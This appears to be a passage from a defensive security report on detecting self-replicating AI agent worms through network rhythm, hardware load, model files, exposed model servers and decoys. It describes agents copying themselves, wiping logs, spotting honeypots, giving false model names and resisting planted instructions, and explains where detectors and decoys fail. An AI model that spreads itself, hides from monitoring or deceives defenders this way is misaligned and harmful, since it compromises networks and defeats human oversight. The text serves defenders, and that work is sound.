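An agent pauses between commands while its model generates text. In the Toronto design, each step uses separate model calls to plan, check the plan against earlier failures, choose an action, summarise the result and judge progress. Only one of these calls leads to a command. If each answer has 200 tokens and arrives at 23 tokens a second, the five calls take about 43 seconds, so a target would receive nothing for most of a minute between commands.

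Between its contacts with the target, a light replica's machine exchanges messages with its inference host over a separate connection. A defender could look for machines that alternate between these two kinds of traffic for hours, including at night. This should raise fewer false alarms than looking for either kind alone, but that is an inference from the design, and no experiment has tested it.

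Research on fingerprinting agents has so far dealt with agents doing ordinary work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, which identifies the agent a person is using from the encrypted traffic between them. According to Canale and Soulis, its F1 score was 0.866. The researchers chose prompts that would bring out each agent's characteristic behaviour, because arbitrary prompts often produced generic exchanges. Defenders cannot choose the prompts given to an attacker's agent, so its traffic may be harder to identify.

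Agents that search the web are easy to recognise even when they run locally. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains with distinctive timing, whereas people browse more sporadically. The researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts from the addresses and times alone. A worm that looks up published flaws might leave a similar but shorter trail, if the network lets it browse.

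Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of agents that shared a local model, a setup slightly closer to a group of light replicas. Their classifier was about 86% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. The tasks included coding, bargaining and medical reasoning, but not breaking into computers. When the classifier observed only one agent, its accuracy was 67% to 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one form of organisation and tested on another. A classifier trained on one captured worm might do much worse on another with a different harness.

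Detectors mainly confuse agents with legitimate automation. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A program that installs software, for example, holds a connection to a remote server and runs commands, just as an agent does. In their experiment, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider, so it flagged none of them.

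The experiment used one workstation and 24 test programs, so it is weak evidence of false-alarm rates elsewhere. The method also can't be applied directly, because it relies on a catalogue of AI providers, which won't include a hijacked machine. Defenders can instead list the agents and model servers they have approved and look for the same behaviour anywhere else. This works only if employees report the agents they use, and many evidently don't.

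### One infected machine among 10,000

Each of these signals also appears in harmless traffic, which is a serious problem because infections are rare. Suppose one machine in a network of 10,000 is infected, and a detector flags 95% of infected machines and 1% of clean ones. It will probably flag the infected machine, but it will also flag about 100 clean ones, so a flagged machine has less than a 1% chance of being infected. If checking each machine takes half an hour, the team will need about 50 hours to check them all.

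Jung and colleagues' results show how much the proportion of correct alarms depends on the share of attackers among the computers tested. At the larger laboratory, their method had a 1.2% false-alarm rate and raised 33 false alarms and 13,867 correct ones, because most of the outside computers they tested were scanners or worms. At the same rate, a company with one infected machine among 10,000 would get about 117 false alarms and at most one correct one.

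A stricter classifier setting reduces false alarms but misses more infections. McDonald and Bar Or calculated how well a classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a setting strict enough to find only 5% of the money laundering conversations produced no false alarms. At a looser setting that found 10%, precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct flag.

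Even the perfect scores in that study are uncertain, as the researchers caution. They had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. Finding no false alarms in that many is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one in 3,900, or two to three per 10,000 conversations. Anyone offering a detector for rare infections should be able to show results on far more ordinary traffic than this.

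Combining signals helps much more than improving any one of them. Suppose there are three signals, each with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

| Signals that must agree | Chance of detecting the infected machine | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged machine is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90% | 1 | 47% |
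| Three | 86% | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring two signals lowers the detection rate by five percentage points and removes 99% of the false alarms. There is some evidence that combining signals works for agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, cites earlier work in which behaviour and browser details together identified agents better than either did alone.

False alarms are rarely independent. A developer who runs an approved coding agent and downloads models could trigger the alarms for weights, inference and rhythm in one afternoon. If one in ten of the machines that falsely trigger one alarm also trigger the second, there are 10 false alarms instead of the 1 expected if they were independent. That list is still manageable, but defenders should measure the overlap on their own network before relying on the table.

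A rule that requires particular signals to occur together can also miss the agent. For example, a rule that requires both a weight transfer and inference traffic would miss every light replica and many full ones. It is better to look for the two forms separately, using scanning and inference traffic as evidence for a light replica, and scanning and a weight transfer as evidence for a full one. The agent's rhythm and signs on the machine itself can count as evidence for either.

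Signals from different machines can also be combined. A worm's copies communicate with one another, so the alarms they trigger should be less scattered than false alarms. If a machine that triggers the inference alarm has just exchanged traffic with one that triggered the scanning alarm, both machines deserve attention before the others that raised alarms.

Many false alarms also recur because the same crawler or backup server triggers them every day. Once defenders have explained an alarm, they can exempt the activity that caused it. Jung and colleagues found that three of their 33 false alarms came from computers replying to connections from inside the laboratory, and an exemption would have removed these without changing the test. An exemption should cover only the explained connections, not the whole machine. Otherwise, an agent that takes over an exempt vulnerability scanner can scan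 the entire network without raising an alarm.

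## Finding a model running on a machine that should not run one

Defenders can detect a full replica's reasoning from the load it puts on the machine, though not from network traffic. Load is of little use for detecting light replicas.

### What inference does to hardware

A program that runs a model first loads the weights into memory. The 27-billion-weight model in the Palisade chain takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, either in the GPU's memory or in the machine's main memory. Some programs read the weights through the operating system's file cache, so a tool that counts only a program's private memory can miss most of the weights.

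To generate one token, the processor then has to read through the weights again. For a model that uses all its weights every time, the memory traffic is roughly

traffic per second = size of the weights × tokens per second.

A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, so generating ten tokens a second requires reading about 40 GB from memory each second. An ordinary office PC can read at most about 50 GB a second. This estimate of memory traffic is too high for models that use only some of their weights for each token, and for servers that answer several queries in one pass through the weights.

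All this work draws power. A large data-centre GPU can use 700 watts under load and less than 100 when idle.

| Effect of inference | What to measure | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fill memory | Main memory and GPU memory held by each process | Endpoint software, GPU driver; the hypervisor sees only totals |
| Processor or GPU is busy | Utilisation, minute by minute | Endpoint software, GPU driver, hypervisor |
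| Each token causes memory traffic | Performance counters built into the chip | Endpoint software with administrator rights, GPU driver, some hypervisors |
| Power use rises | Watts | GPU driver, server management controller, power meter at the outlet |

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server. It can measure how much memory and processor time a virtual machine uses, but it normally can't identify which program inside is using them. If a virtual machine has direct control of a GPU, the hypervisor may provide very little information about what the GPU is doing.

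### The checks, in order

Defenders can start by searching for model files and runtimes, the programs that load weights and run the model. This search is easy, and on most office PCs any match is worth investigating. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that people usually share models for local use as GGUF files. These files begin with the letters "GGUF", so a search of file contents will find them even if someone has renamed them. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. The toolkit's filter for local models looks for the names of three runtimes (Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM) and two file formats (GGUF and safetensors).

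File size is another clue. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of model servers reachable from the internet, found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the compression formats it recorded. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, which take up about 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits each. Searching for unexplained files above 3 GB would find most models big enough to worry about today, including those in unfamiliar formats, but it would also return many videos and disk images.

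Defenders can next check for unexpected processes holding GPU memory. The GPU driver can list each process and the memory it has reserved. Design software on an engineer's PC may hold several gigabytes, but no program on an accountant's PC should hold nearly that much. A model server often keeps the weights loaded between queries, so this check can find a model even when it is idle. On a machine without a suitable GPU, defenders can check main memory the same way.

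Defenders can next look for new listening services, which are programs that wait for connections. The model server Ollama listens on port 11434 and by default accepts connections only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the network. An inference host that serves light replicas usually needs a similar service that is open to the network. Defenders can compare each machine's open ports with last week's list, then send a harmless request to any new service to see whether it answers like a model server. A program can also run a model without a server, so a machine with no new open ports may still be running one.

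The last check compares hardware load with the machine's normal pattern. The attack in the earlier example needs 60,000 tokens. An office PC that reads 50 GB a second from memory can generate at most 12.5 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, so the PC would run near its limit for at least 80 minutes per target. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second could finish in four minutes. Four minutes of full load raises an hourly average by only about 7 percentage points, so defenders need readings for each minute on machines with good GPUs.

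Checking for high load comes last because updates, antivirus scans and video calls also cause it, and learning what is normal for a machine takes weeks of records. But this check is probably the hardest for an agent to avoid, because a model that runs slowly enough to blend in also gives defenders more time.

### Illicit mining as the nearest measured case

Nobody has measured how often these checks would find an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from illicit cryptocurrency mining, in which attackers also run long, heavy computations on a victim's hardware.

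In 2017, Tahir and colleagues tested MineGuard, which uses the chip's performance counters to recognise cryptocurrency mining in virtual machines and ordinary processes. It detected about 99.7% of mining on both CPUs and GPUs, and added less than 0.01% to the machine's workload. Outguard, which Kharraz and colleagues presented in 2019, uses seven behavioural features to identify web pages that mine in visitors' browsers. It detected 97.9% of mining pages, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The researchers then found 6,302 mining sites among the million most popular. At that false-alarm rate, a million harmless sites would produce about 11,000 false alarms. Traffic monitoring has the same problem when infections are rare.

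Detectors for covert inference would probably do worse than detectors for cryptocurrency miners. A miner repeats the same specialised calculation without pause, and few legitimate programs do anything like it. Inference consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which image processing, scientific software and the AI features in ordinary programs also do. It also stops whenever the agent is waiting for a command to finish.

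Performance counters could therefore plausibly show that a machine is running a language model, but not whether anyone approved it. That would be enough on a payroll server, where no language model should be running. The 99.7% figure shouldn't be used to promise the same result on a research cluster, where some models may be approved.

### Malware that already uses language models

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the program sent prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, through Ollama and ran the scripts the model returned. People had submitted copies to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, but ESET had not seen it in an attack. PromptLock turned out to be part of an academic study, as Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains.

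Reports described PromptLock's model as local, which could be misread to mean that it must run on the victim's machine. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the New York University prototype behind PromptLock. The program needs only the address of a server that accepts queries in a common format, and that server can be anywhere. The victim's machine receives a small program containing written instructions and a script interpreter, which can run the model's scripts in memory without saving them. A search of that machine for a 20-billion-weight model might therefore find nothing. PromptLock didn't spread between machines, but it would look like a light replica to someone checking the hardware.

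Much of the other language-model malware from 2025 depended on vendors' models. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal files for vendors' API keys, which have recognisable structures. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers also searched for prompts stored inside programs and used a language model to judge whether they were malicious. This hunt led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind.

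Google's threat intelligence group reported similar cases that year. PolySwarm, a security company, says in its summary that PROMPTFLUX contained keys for Google's Gemini, used the model to disguise its code, and spread to removable drives. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukrainian targets, got commands from a model through Hugging Face. A hunter could look for the keys stored in PROMPTFLUX and for either program's calls to a hosted model.

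A 2026 successor hands more decisions to models but still relies on vendors. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) analyses CLOSEDQUORUM, a 16.4 MB Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Up to four commercial models vote on its next action, so no human has to direct it. Talos could not confirm that anyone had used it, and the public version contained only placeholder keys. In October, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reported another AI-integrated system for controlling hijacked machines, this one found in the wild.

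Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, which has up to 24 filters for signs of AI use. The filters search text extracted from files, records of what the files did in test environments, and antivirus labels. An agent with its own model would lack some of the clues these searches relied on.

| Clue | Full replica | Light replica |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keys | Absent | Absent |
| Calls to a vendor | Absent | Absent |
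| Stored prompts | Likely | Likely |
| Commands formatted for the model's tools | Likely | Likely |
| Names of local runtimes and model formats | Likely | Mostly absent |

Prompts are the best remaining clue for both forms, since the harness has to give the model instructions. Defenders should look for them in memory as well as in files, because an agent can rewrite or disguise its stored text. Searching for the runtime names also turns up legitimate local AI programs, so Fetterman treats such matches only as evidence that AI is present and looks for suspicious behaviour before drawing a conclusion.

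McBroom (2026) reports in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that only 12 of the 405 AI-enabled samples collected by the security company Palo Alto Networks had appeared on machines running its endpoint software. The rest existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal. McBroom concludes that existing tools catch this malware because AI changes how the code is written, not how it runs.

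The company sells those tools, and its records cannot include malware the tools missed. Most of the samples were also prototypes. Still, the argument is somewhat persuasive for a self-propagating agent, which must steal passwords, start processes and change settings whatever model it uses. An organisation without endpoint detection should install it before paying for a specialised tool for finding models.

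### Model servers that anyone can use

An agent can also use a model server that somebody has left open instead of installing its own model. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, attackers who want inference without the vendors' payment trails and abuse checks "steal it, find it free, or find it unguarded."

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 machines in 130 countries with Ollama exposed to the internet. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. In a more recent count, published in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, in April 2026 and found over 25,000 servers. Talos had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025.

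Insecurestack argues that better indexing cannot explain all of this 22-fold rise. Better indexing may explain most of it, because the SentinelLABS scans had already found a core of similar size. The scans' total of 175,108 is much larger because it includes every machine that appeared at any time.

An exposed model server already has the weights, runtime and hardware an agent needs, and often requires no login. An agent that uses one doesn't have to install a model, a step that failed in nearly a third of the Toronto attempts. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 highly capable servers with an average uptime of 87%. However, many exposed servers run models no larger than the one that struggled in the test by You and colleagues, so those servers are probably not much use to an agent yet.

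The owner of an abused model server won't find a new model file, process or port. The remaining signs are extra load and, if the server keeps a log, queries from unfamiliar addresses. Raz and colleagues also expect malware to look for model servers inside the networks it enters, so a server hidden from the internet still needs protection. Owners can limit it to connections from its own machine, or require a login with a separate key and usage limit for each user. The keys and limits let them do much of what a commercial vendor does, including revoking a key that an agent has stolen.

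### Machines where local AI is normal

Model files, runtimes and a busy GPU are normal on a GPU server or a developer's laptop, so defenders there have to find out whose work the model is doing.

Shared GPU servers often have a scheduler that records who is running each job. GPU activity with no matching job should be investigated immediately. On a model server, defenders can compare the query log with the hardware load. Suppose the GPU was busy for six hours overnight, but the log shows only 40,000 tokens of answers. At the 23 tokens a second per request that an H100 produced in the earlier example, even handling one request at a time would have generated about 500,000 tokens. Long prompts might account for some of the difference, but a gap of more than 12-fold suggests that something else was using the GPU.

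An approved list of model files also helps if defenders compare the files' contents and not just their names. Such a list can also protect against model files that carry malware. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model file. The article's title counts the downloads as victims, but someone or something had to run a command to unpack the program, so the number of infections may be much lower.

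Laptops are harder to check because they have no scheduler and their owners try new models all the time. An organisation could limit local models to one approved program, though this will irritate developers. Otherwise, the checks described here will give weak evidence on laptops, and defenders will have to rely more on network signals and signs of stolen credentials.

### TV boxes, cameras and other closed devices

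Many cheap devices cannot run endpoint software, and on some of them the manufacturer's own software can't be trusted. Spur (2026), a company that tracks networks of hijacked devices, examined an Android streaming box with the help of Claude. The box contained a hidden service that could install apps without the owner's consent. The box could also relay other people's traffic through the owner's connection. Comparing such a box with its condition when it was bought helps little, because it was already untrustworthy then.

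Spur says there are far too many kinds of device to audit. The traditional method is to take the device apart, remove chips and copy their contents. With Claude, the team gained system-level access within a few hours, but they needed an isolated laboratory, extra hardware and an engineer checking each step. This approach could help a company decide which model of device to ban, but it isn't a way to check every device in a hotel.

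For devices already in use, defenders mostly have to rely on monitoring network traffic. A TV box should contact a few video and update services, and a camera should contact its recorder. Any connection from either to another device's administration port is suspicious. So is the steady traffic from a light replica's queries or from a model split across several boxes.

Power readings are much less useful for a streaming box, which uses so few watts that the change would be lost in the power use of a household's other appliances. Heat or slow menus might make an owner suspicious, but old boxes are often hot and slow anyway.

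These devices need frequent checks. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects an AI agent built on small models to double its number of infected devices every few days. If the number doubles every three days, defenders would have to remove each device within about 4.3 days on average, and a monthly inspection would be far too late. A company can put such devices on a separate network segment and log their connections continuously, but few households will do either.

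### Measurements the agent cannot change

A worm with administrator rights could undermine every check that runs on the machine itself. Guan and colleagues warn that it could clean the logs. It would also control the operating system that lists the processes, files and open ports, and it could interfere with the endpoint software or the readings that software receives. A clean result from a machine that may be infected is therefore weak evidence, though a suspicious result is still worth acting on.

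Defenders therefore need at least one measurement from a system the agent doesn't control. A hypervisor can measure a virtual machine's memory and processor use from outside. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that reports power and temperature. Data centres also often have power strips with a meter for each outlet. Another machine can check for open ports, though it will miss a model server that accepts only local connections. Each of these gives less detail than endpoint software, and each needs its own password, stored where the agent can't reach it.

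Comparing a server's own readings with those taken from outside it is often more useful than relying on either alone. If the operating system lists no GPU activity while the outlet meter shows the server drawing 400 watts more than it does at idle, one of the readings is wrong. The meter may be faulty, but defenders should isolate the server before they investigate.

They should do the same when endpoint software stops reporting from a machine that is still sending traffic. Monitoring systems often list such a machine as offline, along with laptops that people have closed for the night. The network switch's records show which of these machines are still connected.

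## Using decoys to expose an agent

The detectors described so far have to separate an agent's activity from legitimate work. No legitimate work depends on a honeypot, so even a single connection to it from inside the network is worth investigating. In the earlier example, a traffic detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about 100 clean machines in a network of 10,000. A honeypot raises an alarm only about machines that contact it, and most clean machines have no reason to.

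Decoys still receive some harmless contact from the same inventory tools and stray connection attempts that trigger traffic alarms, and defenders can exempt recurring contact in the same way. Researchers have measured the rest only roughly. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, added decoys to web applications and sent a link-following program through them 117 times. Their system never classed the program as an attacker, but at 95% confidence the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Unlike real users, the program also never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

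Decoys on the open internet are attacked so often that contact with one is little evidence of a self-propagating agent. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts on decoy servers at ten public addresses in about three months, roughly 90,000 a day. A decoy meant to expose an agent inside a network should therefore be unreachable from outside it.

### From empty addresses to whole machines

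The easiest decoy to set up is an address with no machine behind it. A network telescope is a range of such addresses whose incoming traffic defenders record. If 33 machines share a block of 254 addresses, the other 221 can serve as a telescope, which requires only a routing rule and a machine to keep the log. The scan test described earlier needs about four failed connections to flag a computer, but one connection to a telescope is enough.

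The more addresses a telescope covers, the sooner it detects a worm that tries addresses at random. A telescope covering 1/256 of the internet receives one in 256 attempts, so an infected machine making ten attempts a second would contact it after about 26 seconds on average. If a company monitored 254 spare public addresses, the same machine would take nearly 20 days on average to contact one. A worm scanning a company's internal network would reach a spare address much sooner, because spare addresses there often outnumber machines. But an agent that works from a list of live machines never contacts a spare address. A telescope also can't show what an agent was trying to do, because it doesn't reply to connection attempts.

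Defenders can plant a credential, meaning a password or key that opens nothing, in a place where a thief would look, such as a configuration file. The login system raises an alarm when anyone tries it. This alarm comes later than a telescope's, because the agent has to get into a machine before it can read the file. But planted credentials are well suited to catching an agent like the Toronto worm, whose replicas shared the passwords they found and tried them on machine after machine. If every machine holds a different planted credential, one login attempt identifies both the machine where the agent found the credential and the machine now using it. Some alarms will be false, because staff and auditing tools also find these files and may try the credentials.

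A fake service is a decoy program that imitates a login server or a device's control page and records what visitors type. Free ones exist, and Cowrie, which imitates an SSH login server, is among the best known, but they take effort to maintain. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, cite a survey of 7,605 decoys on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months. They also disabled one kind of decoy while its ports still looked open and its log showed nothing. Defenders should therefore test a decoy by sending it an ordinary request and checking that the request appears in the log. Some newer fake services use a language model to write each reply. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing them, limits the decoy's cost to $10 a run, which is a lot for a service that somebody might scan all day.

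A full decoy machine runs a real operating system with real weaknesses. An agent can break in and start a replica there, so defenders may obtain its harness, its instructions and the address of its inference host, which simpler decoys rarely provide. If the isolation fails, though, the worm has gained a working machine, so the decoy should have no GPU, too little memory to run a model, and no access to anything outside its own segment. But a light replica does nothing useful to observe if it can't contact its model, so defenders who want to study one have to allow that single connection while someone watches.

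### How many decoys it takes

Suppose d of the N machines that an agent can reach are decoys, and the agent picks its targets at random. Each pick misses the decoys with probability 1 − d/N, so the chance that the agent has touched none of them after k targets is about

(1 − d/N)^k.

Suppose 5% of targets are decoys and an agent picks targets at random. Its chance of avoiding every decoy is 0.95^13 = 0.51 after 13 targets and 0.95^14 = 0.49 after 14, so detection becomes more likely than not at the 14th target.

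| Share of decoys | Targets for an even chance | Targets for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |

The formula includes cases where the agent picks the same machine twice, so in a small network segment it slightly underestimates the chance that the agent hits a decoy. With one decoy among 20 machines, an agent that never repeats a target has an even chance of hitting the decoy within 10 targets.

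By its fourteenth target, the agent has attacked about 13 real machines. At the Toronto worm's exploitation rate of 44%, it would have compromised nearly six of them. Decoys limit how far an outbreak spreads before anyone notices, but only a dense set of them limits it to one or two machines.

The number k counts the targets of all replicas combined. If 20 replicas attack three targets each and 5% of possible targets are decoys, there is a 95% chance that at least one replica touches a decoy, but only a 14% chance that any particular replica does. An alarm from a decoy is therefore good evidence that a worm is present, but the lack of an alarm about a particular machine is hardly any evidence that it is clean.

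An agent that scans first will usually be found much sooner. The Toronto worm began by scanning the local network, so it would have contacted every decoy in its block before choosing a target. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a practice version of a company login system. The agent contacted a decoy during its first scan, and a firewall linked to the decoy automatically blocked the agent's address. The test comes from a company that sells the decoy, and the attacker was a single agent with no replicas to continue from other addresses.

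### When the agent chooses its targets

If an agent chooses its targets instead of picking them at random, its chance of picking a decoy may be higher or lower than d/N. If decoys make up 5% of machines but each looks three times as attractive as a real one, they draw 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95) = 14% of the picks, and the agent has an even chance of hitting at least one decoy within five targets. If the agent skips four fifths of the decoys, the rest make up about 1% of the machines it considers, and it reaches an even chance only after 67 targets.

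An agent can avoid touching a decoy only if it already knows about it, for instance from a list that an earlier copy compiled. Defenders can influence those lists by adding the decoy to the company directory or to the saved connections on ordinary machines, which will place it among the agent's known targets.

An agent usually becomes suspicious of a decoy only after contacting it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can drop a host when they suspect a decoy and spend their limited budget elsewhere. This helped them compromise real hosts in a group that included decoys. But the agents became suspicious by interacting with the host, so a decoy could already have recorded the visit. Even if the agent leaves early, that record is still useful to defenders who act on the first contact rather than wait for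 a long recording.

### Whether agents recognise decoys

Cordeiro and colleagues tested this with three local models of 27 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines in the Palisade experiment. Without being told what to look for, the models correctly identified 19% of the decoys. When the instructions described the telltale signs, they identified 97% and wrongly flagged the one real service as a decoy 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the uninstructed models encountered the evidence but didn't recognize it as deception.

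The recognition rate averaged 19% but varied widely between decoys. Without help, the models recognised Cowrie, the imitation login server, in 68% of cases but the imitation industrial equipment in only 11%. Cowrie is probably the decoy a small company would install first.

An attacker can easily add a paragraph about decoys to the agent's instructions, so defenders should plan for a recognition rate closer to 97%. That figure applies to three free decoy programs whose telltale signs are public, and a decoy built from a real operating system should have fewer of them. Decoys can also stall an agent. PentestGPT, an older attack framework in the same experiment, never reached a real verdict on 62% of the decoys, mostly because it got stuck trying to get a response from them.

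Other evidence suggests that models take bait readily. *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by the security company Horizon3, tested 21 models on 10,962 attack decisions. According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), it found that AI attackers fell for deception more often than humans did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the human testers took the bait about 37% of the time. The models were choosing from written scenarios, which are easier to study than live attacks but less realistic. In *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Chee (2026) reports that research by Horizon3 and another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity, found AI attacks strongest at breaking in and weaker afterwards. This agrees with the Palisade replication tests and favours decoys that an agent meets after it has broken in.

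In live attacks, some models fall for decoys more often than others. Roh and colleagues planted false secrets for two AI attackers to find. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. The other attacker was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026. In the tests, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those runs, its report labelled something else a decoy.

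### Telling an agent from a script or a person

A connection to a decoy doesn't by itself show whether it came from a script, a person or an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research designed their decoys to tell these apart. They modified Cowrie so that its greeting, some of its files and the output of common commands contained instructions addressed to a language model, such as a request to enter a particular word. An ordinary script can't understand the request, but a person can, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents, built on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Most scripts are as fast as the agents, so both tests are needed.

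The researchers called a visitor a potential AI agent if it followed the instruction, and a confirmed one if it also answered quickly. They found eight potential agents among the first 8.1 million attempts, but suspected that one was a human playing along, because it took more than ten seconds between commands. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page gives the latest count, which runs to December 2025: 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. That is less than one potential agent per million interactions. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

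*Hunting for AI Hackers*, one of the project's own accounts, concludes that AI attackers exist but are rare. That seems right for 2025, though the method misses some AI attackers because a model that ignores the planted instruction looks like a script. The account also acknowledges that more advanced attackers may avoid weakly protected servers and go after valuable ones.

The timing test would work poorly on a self-propagating agent. At the 23 tokens a second from the earlier H100 example, a model generates about 39 tokens in 1.7 seconds, barely enough for a short command without prior reasoning. The linked TV boxes wouldn't finish a single token in that time. At best, such agents could be counted as potential agents, alongside slow humans. The figures are also a year old and end before ARTEX existed.

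More recent field data are limited. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) mention a small deployment of a newer kind of decoy that has recorded real attacks by AI agents, including one that ran DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, but they don't give the total number of attacks.

### Planted instructions and newer models

The text in the Palisade decoys was meant only to make agents reveal themselves. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), by Pasquini and two colleagues, describes a system called Mantis, whose decoys go further by inserting instructions into their replies to disrupt the attack. The paper acknowledges that success depends largely on whether an attacker can modify the model to resist such text.

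Two years later, models resist planted messages fairly well. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues had five current models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attack a server. A planted message posing as a note from the user told the agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, no agent revealed its true model. Every agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of the 21 runs the researchers could judge, the agent then called the machine a trap.

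The message still had some value as an alarm. The agents sent 27 replies to the address it gave, either empty or with a false name. A conventional script would have sent none, so the replies would have been enough for a defender who only wanted to know whether a language model was involved. But an agent can also learn from the message. One warned in its report that others should treat the address as a trap, and a worm's replicas could share such a warning.

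Building the question into the service worked much better. The service refused to open a session until the client filled in a field naming its model, which looks to an agent like one more technical requirement for getting credentials. Agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the same five models, and none treated the field as hostile during the attack. The service then asked for short written records, such as a note about a planned change, and a classifier compared their style with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs.

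An attacker can instruct the agent to give a false model name. In tests with six models, agents given this instruction gave the false name in 92% of runs. A classifier still identified the right model from its writing style in 77% of those runs, although it had already seen samples from all six. Knowing the model helps a defender estimate how much memory it needs, and therefore which machines in the inventory could be acting as inference hosts.

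There is little evidence on models small enough to travel with a worm. Qwen3.8-27B was one of the 15 models, and the methods identified it correctly in 90% of its runs, about the average. Nobody tested the planted message on it. Smaller models may be easier to fool with a planted message, but they may also be too confused to follow its instructions.

### Decoys that occupy an agent or lead it away

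Other researchers give the agent false information and let it draw its own conclusions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes methods that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as bias and limited memory, to mislead or stall attacking agents. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these methods protected all 11 practice machines in the test, and that most of the methods needed no planted instructions.

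Roh and colleagues summarise two systems from 2026 that had very different results. AgentSnare uses a trail of hints to lead an agent into an imitation machine. In tests on 15 tasks, with three tries at each, no agent exploited the real target. AgentTrap places false endpoints next to the vulnerable one, and lowered attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both systems leave the real weakness reachable, so they work only as long as the agent follows the decoys.

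Roh and colleagues tried to remove that dependence. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where an attacker will strike, and plans fake pages and credentials. This took 7 to 16 minutes and about $2 per application. During the attack, ordinary software watches each visitor. Once a visitor uses a planted credential, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point, the software sends all of that visitor's further requests to an isolated copy of the application.

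| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no decoys | With decoys and isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The zero in the second row covers only 31 of the 40 tasks. Seven protected runs were invalid because ARTEX used a web tool, and two tasks never ran because of set-up failures. The zero out of 20 on new tasks is better evidence, since the researchers hadn't tuned anything to those tasks. The decoys did not make ARTEX a worse attacker; its exploits still worked in 12 of those 20 runs, though against the copy.

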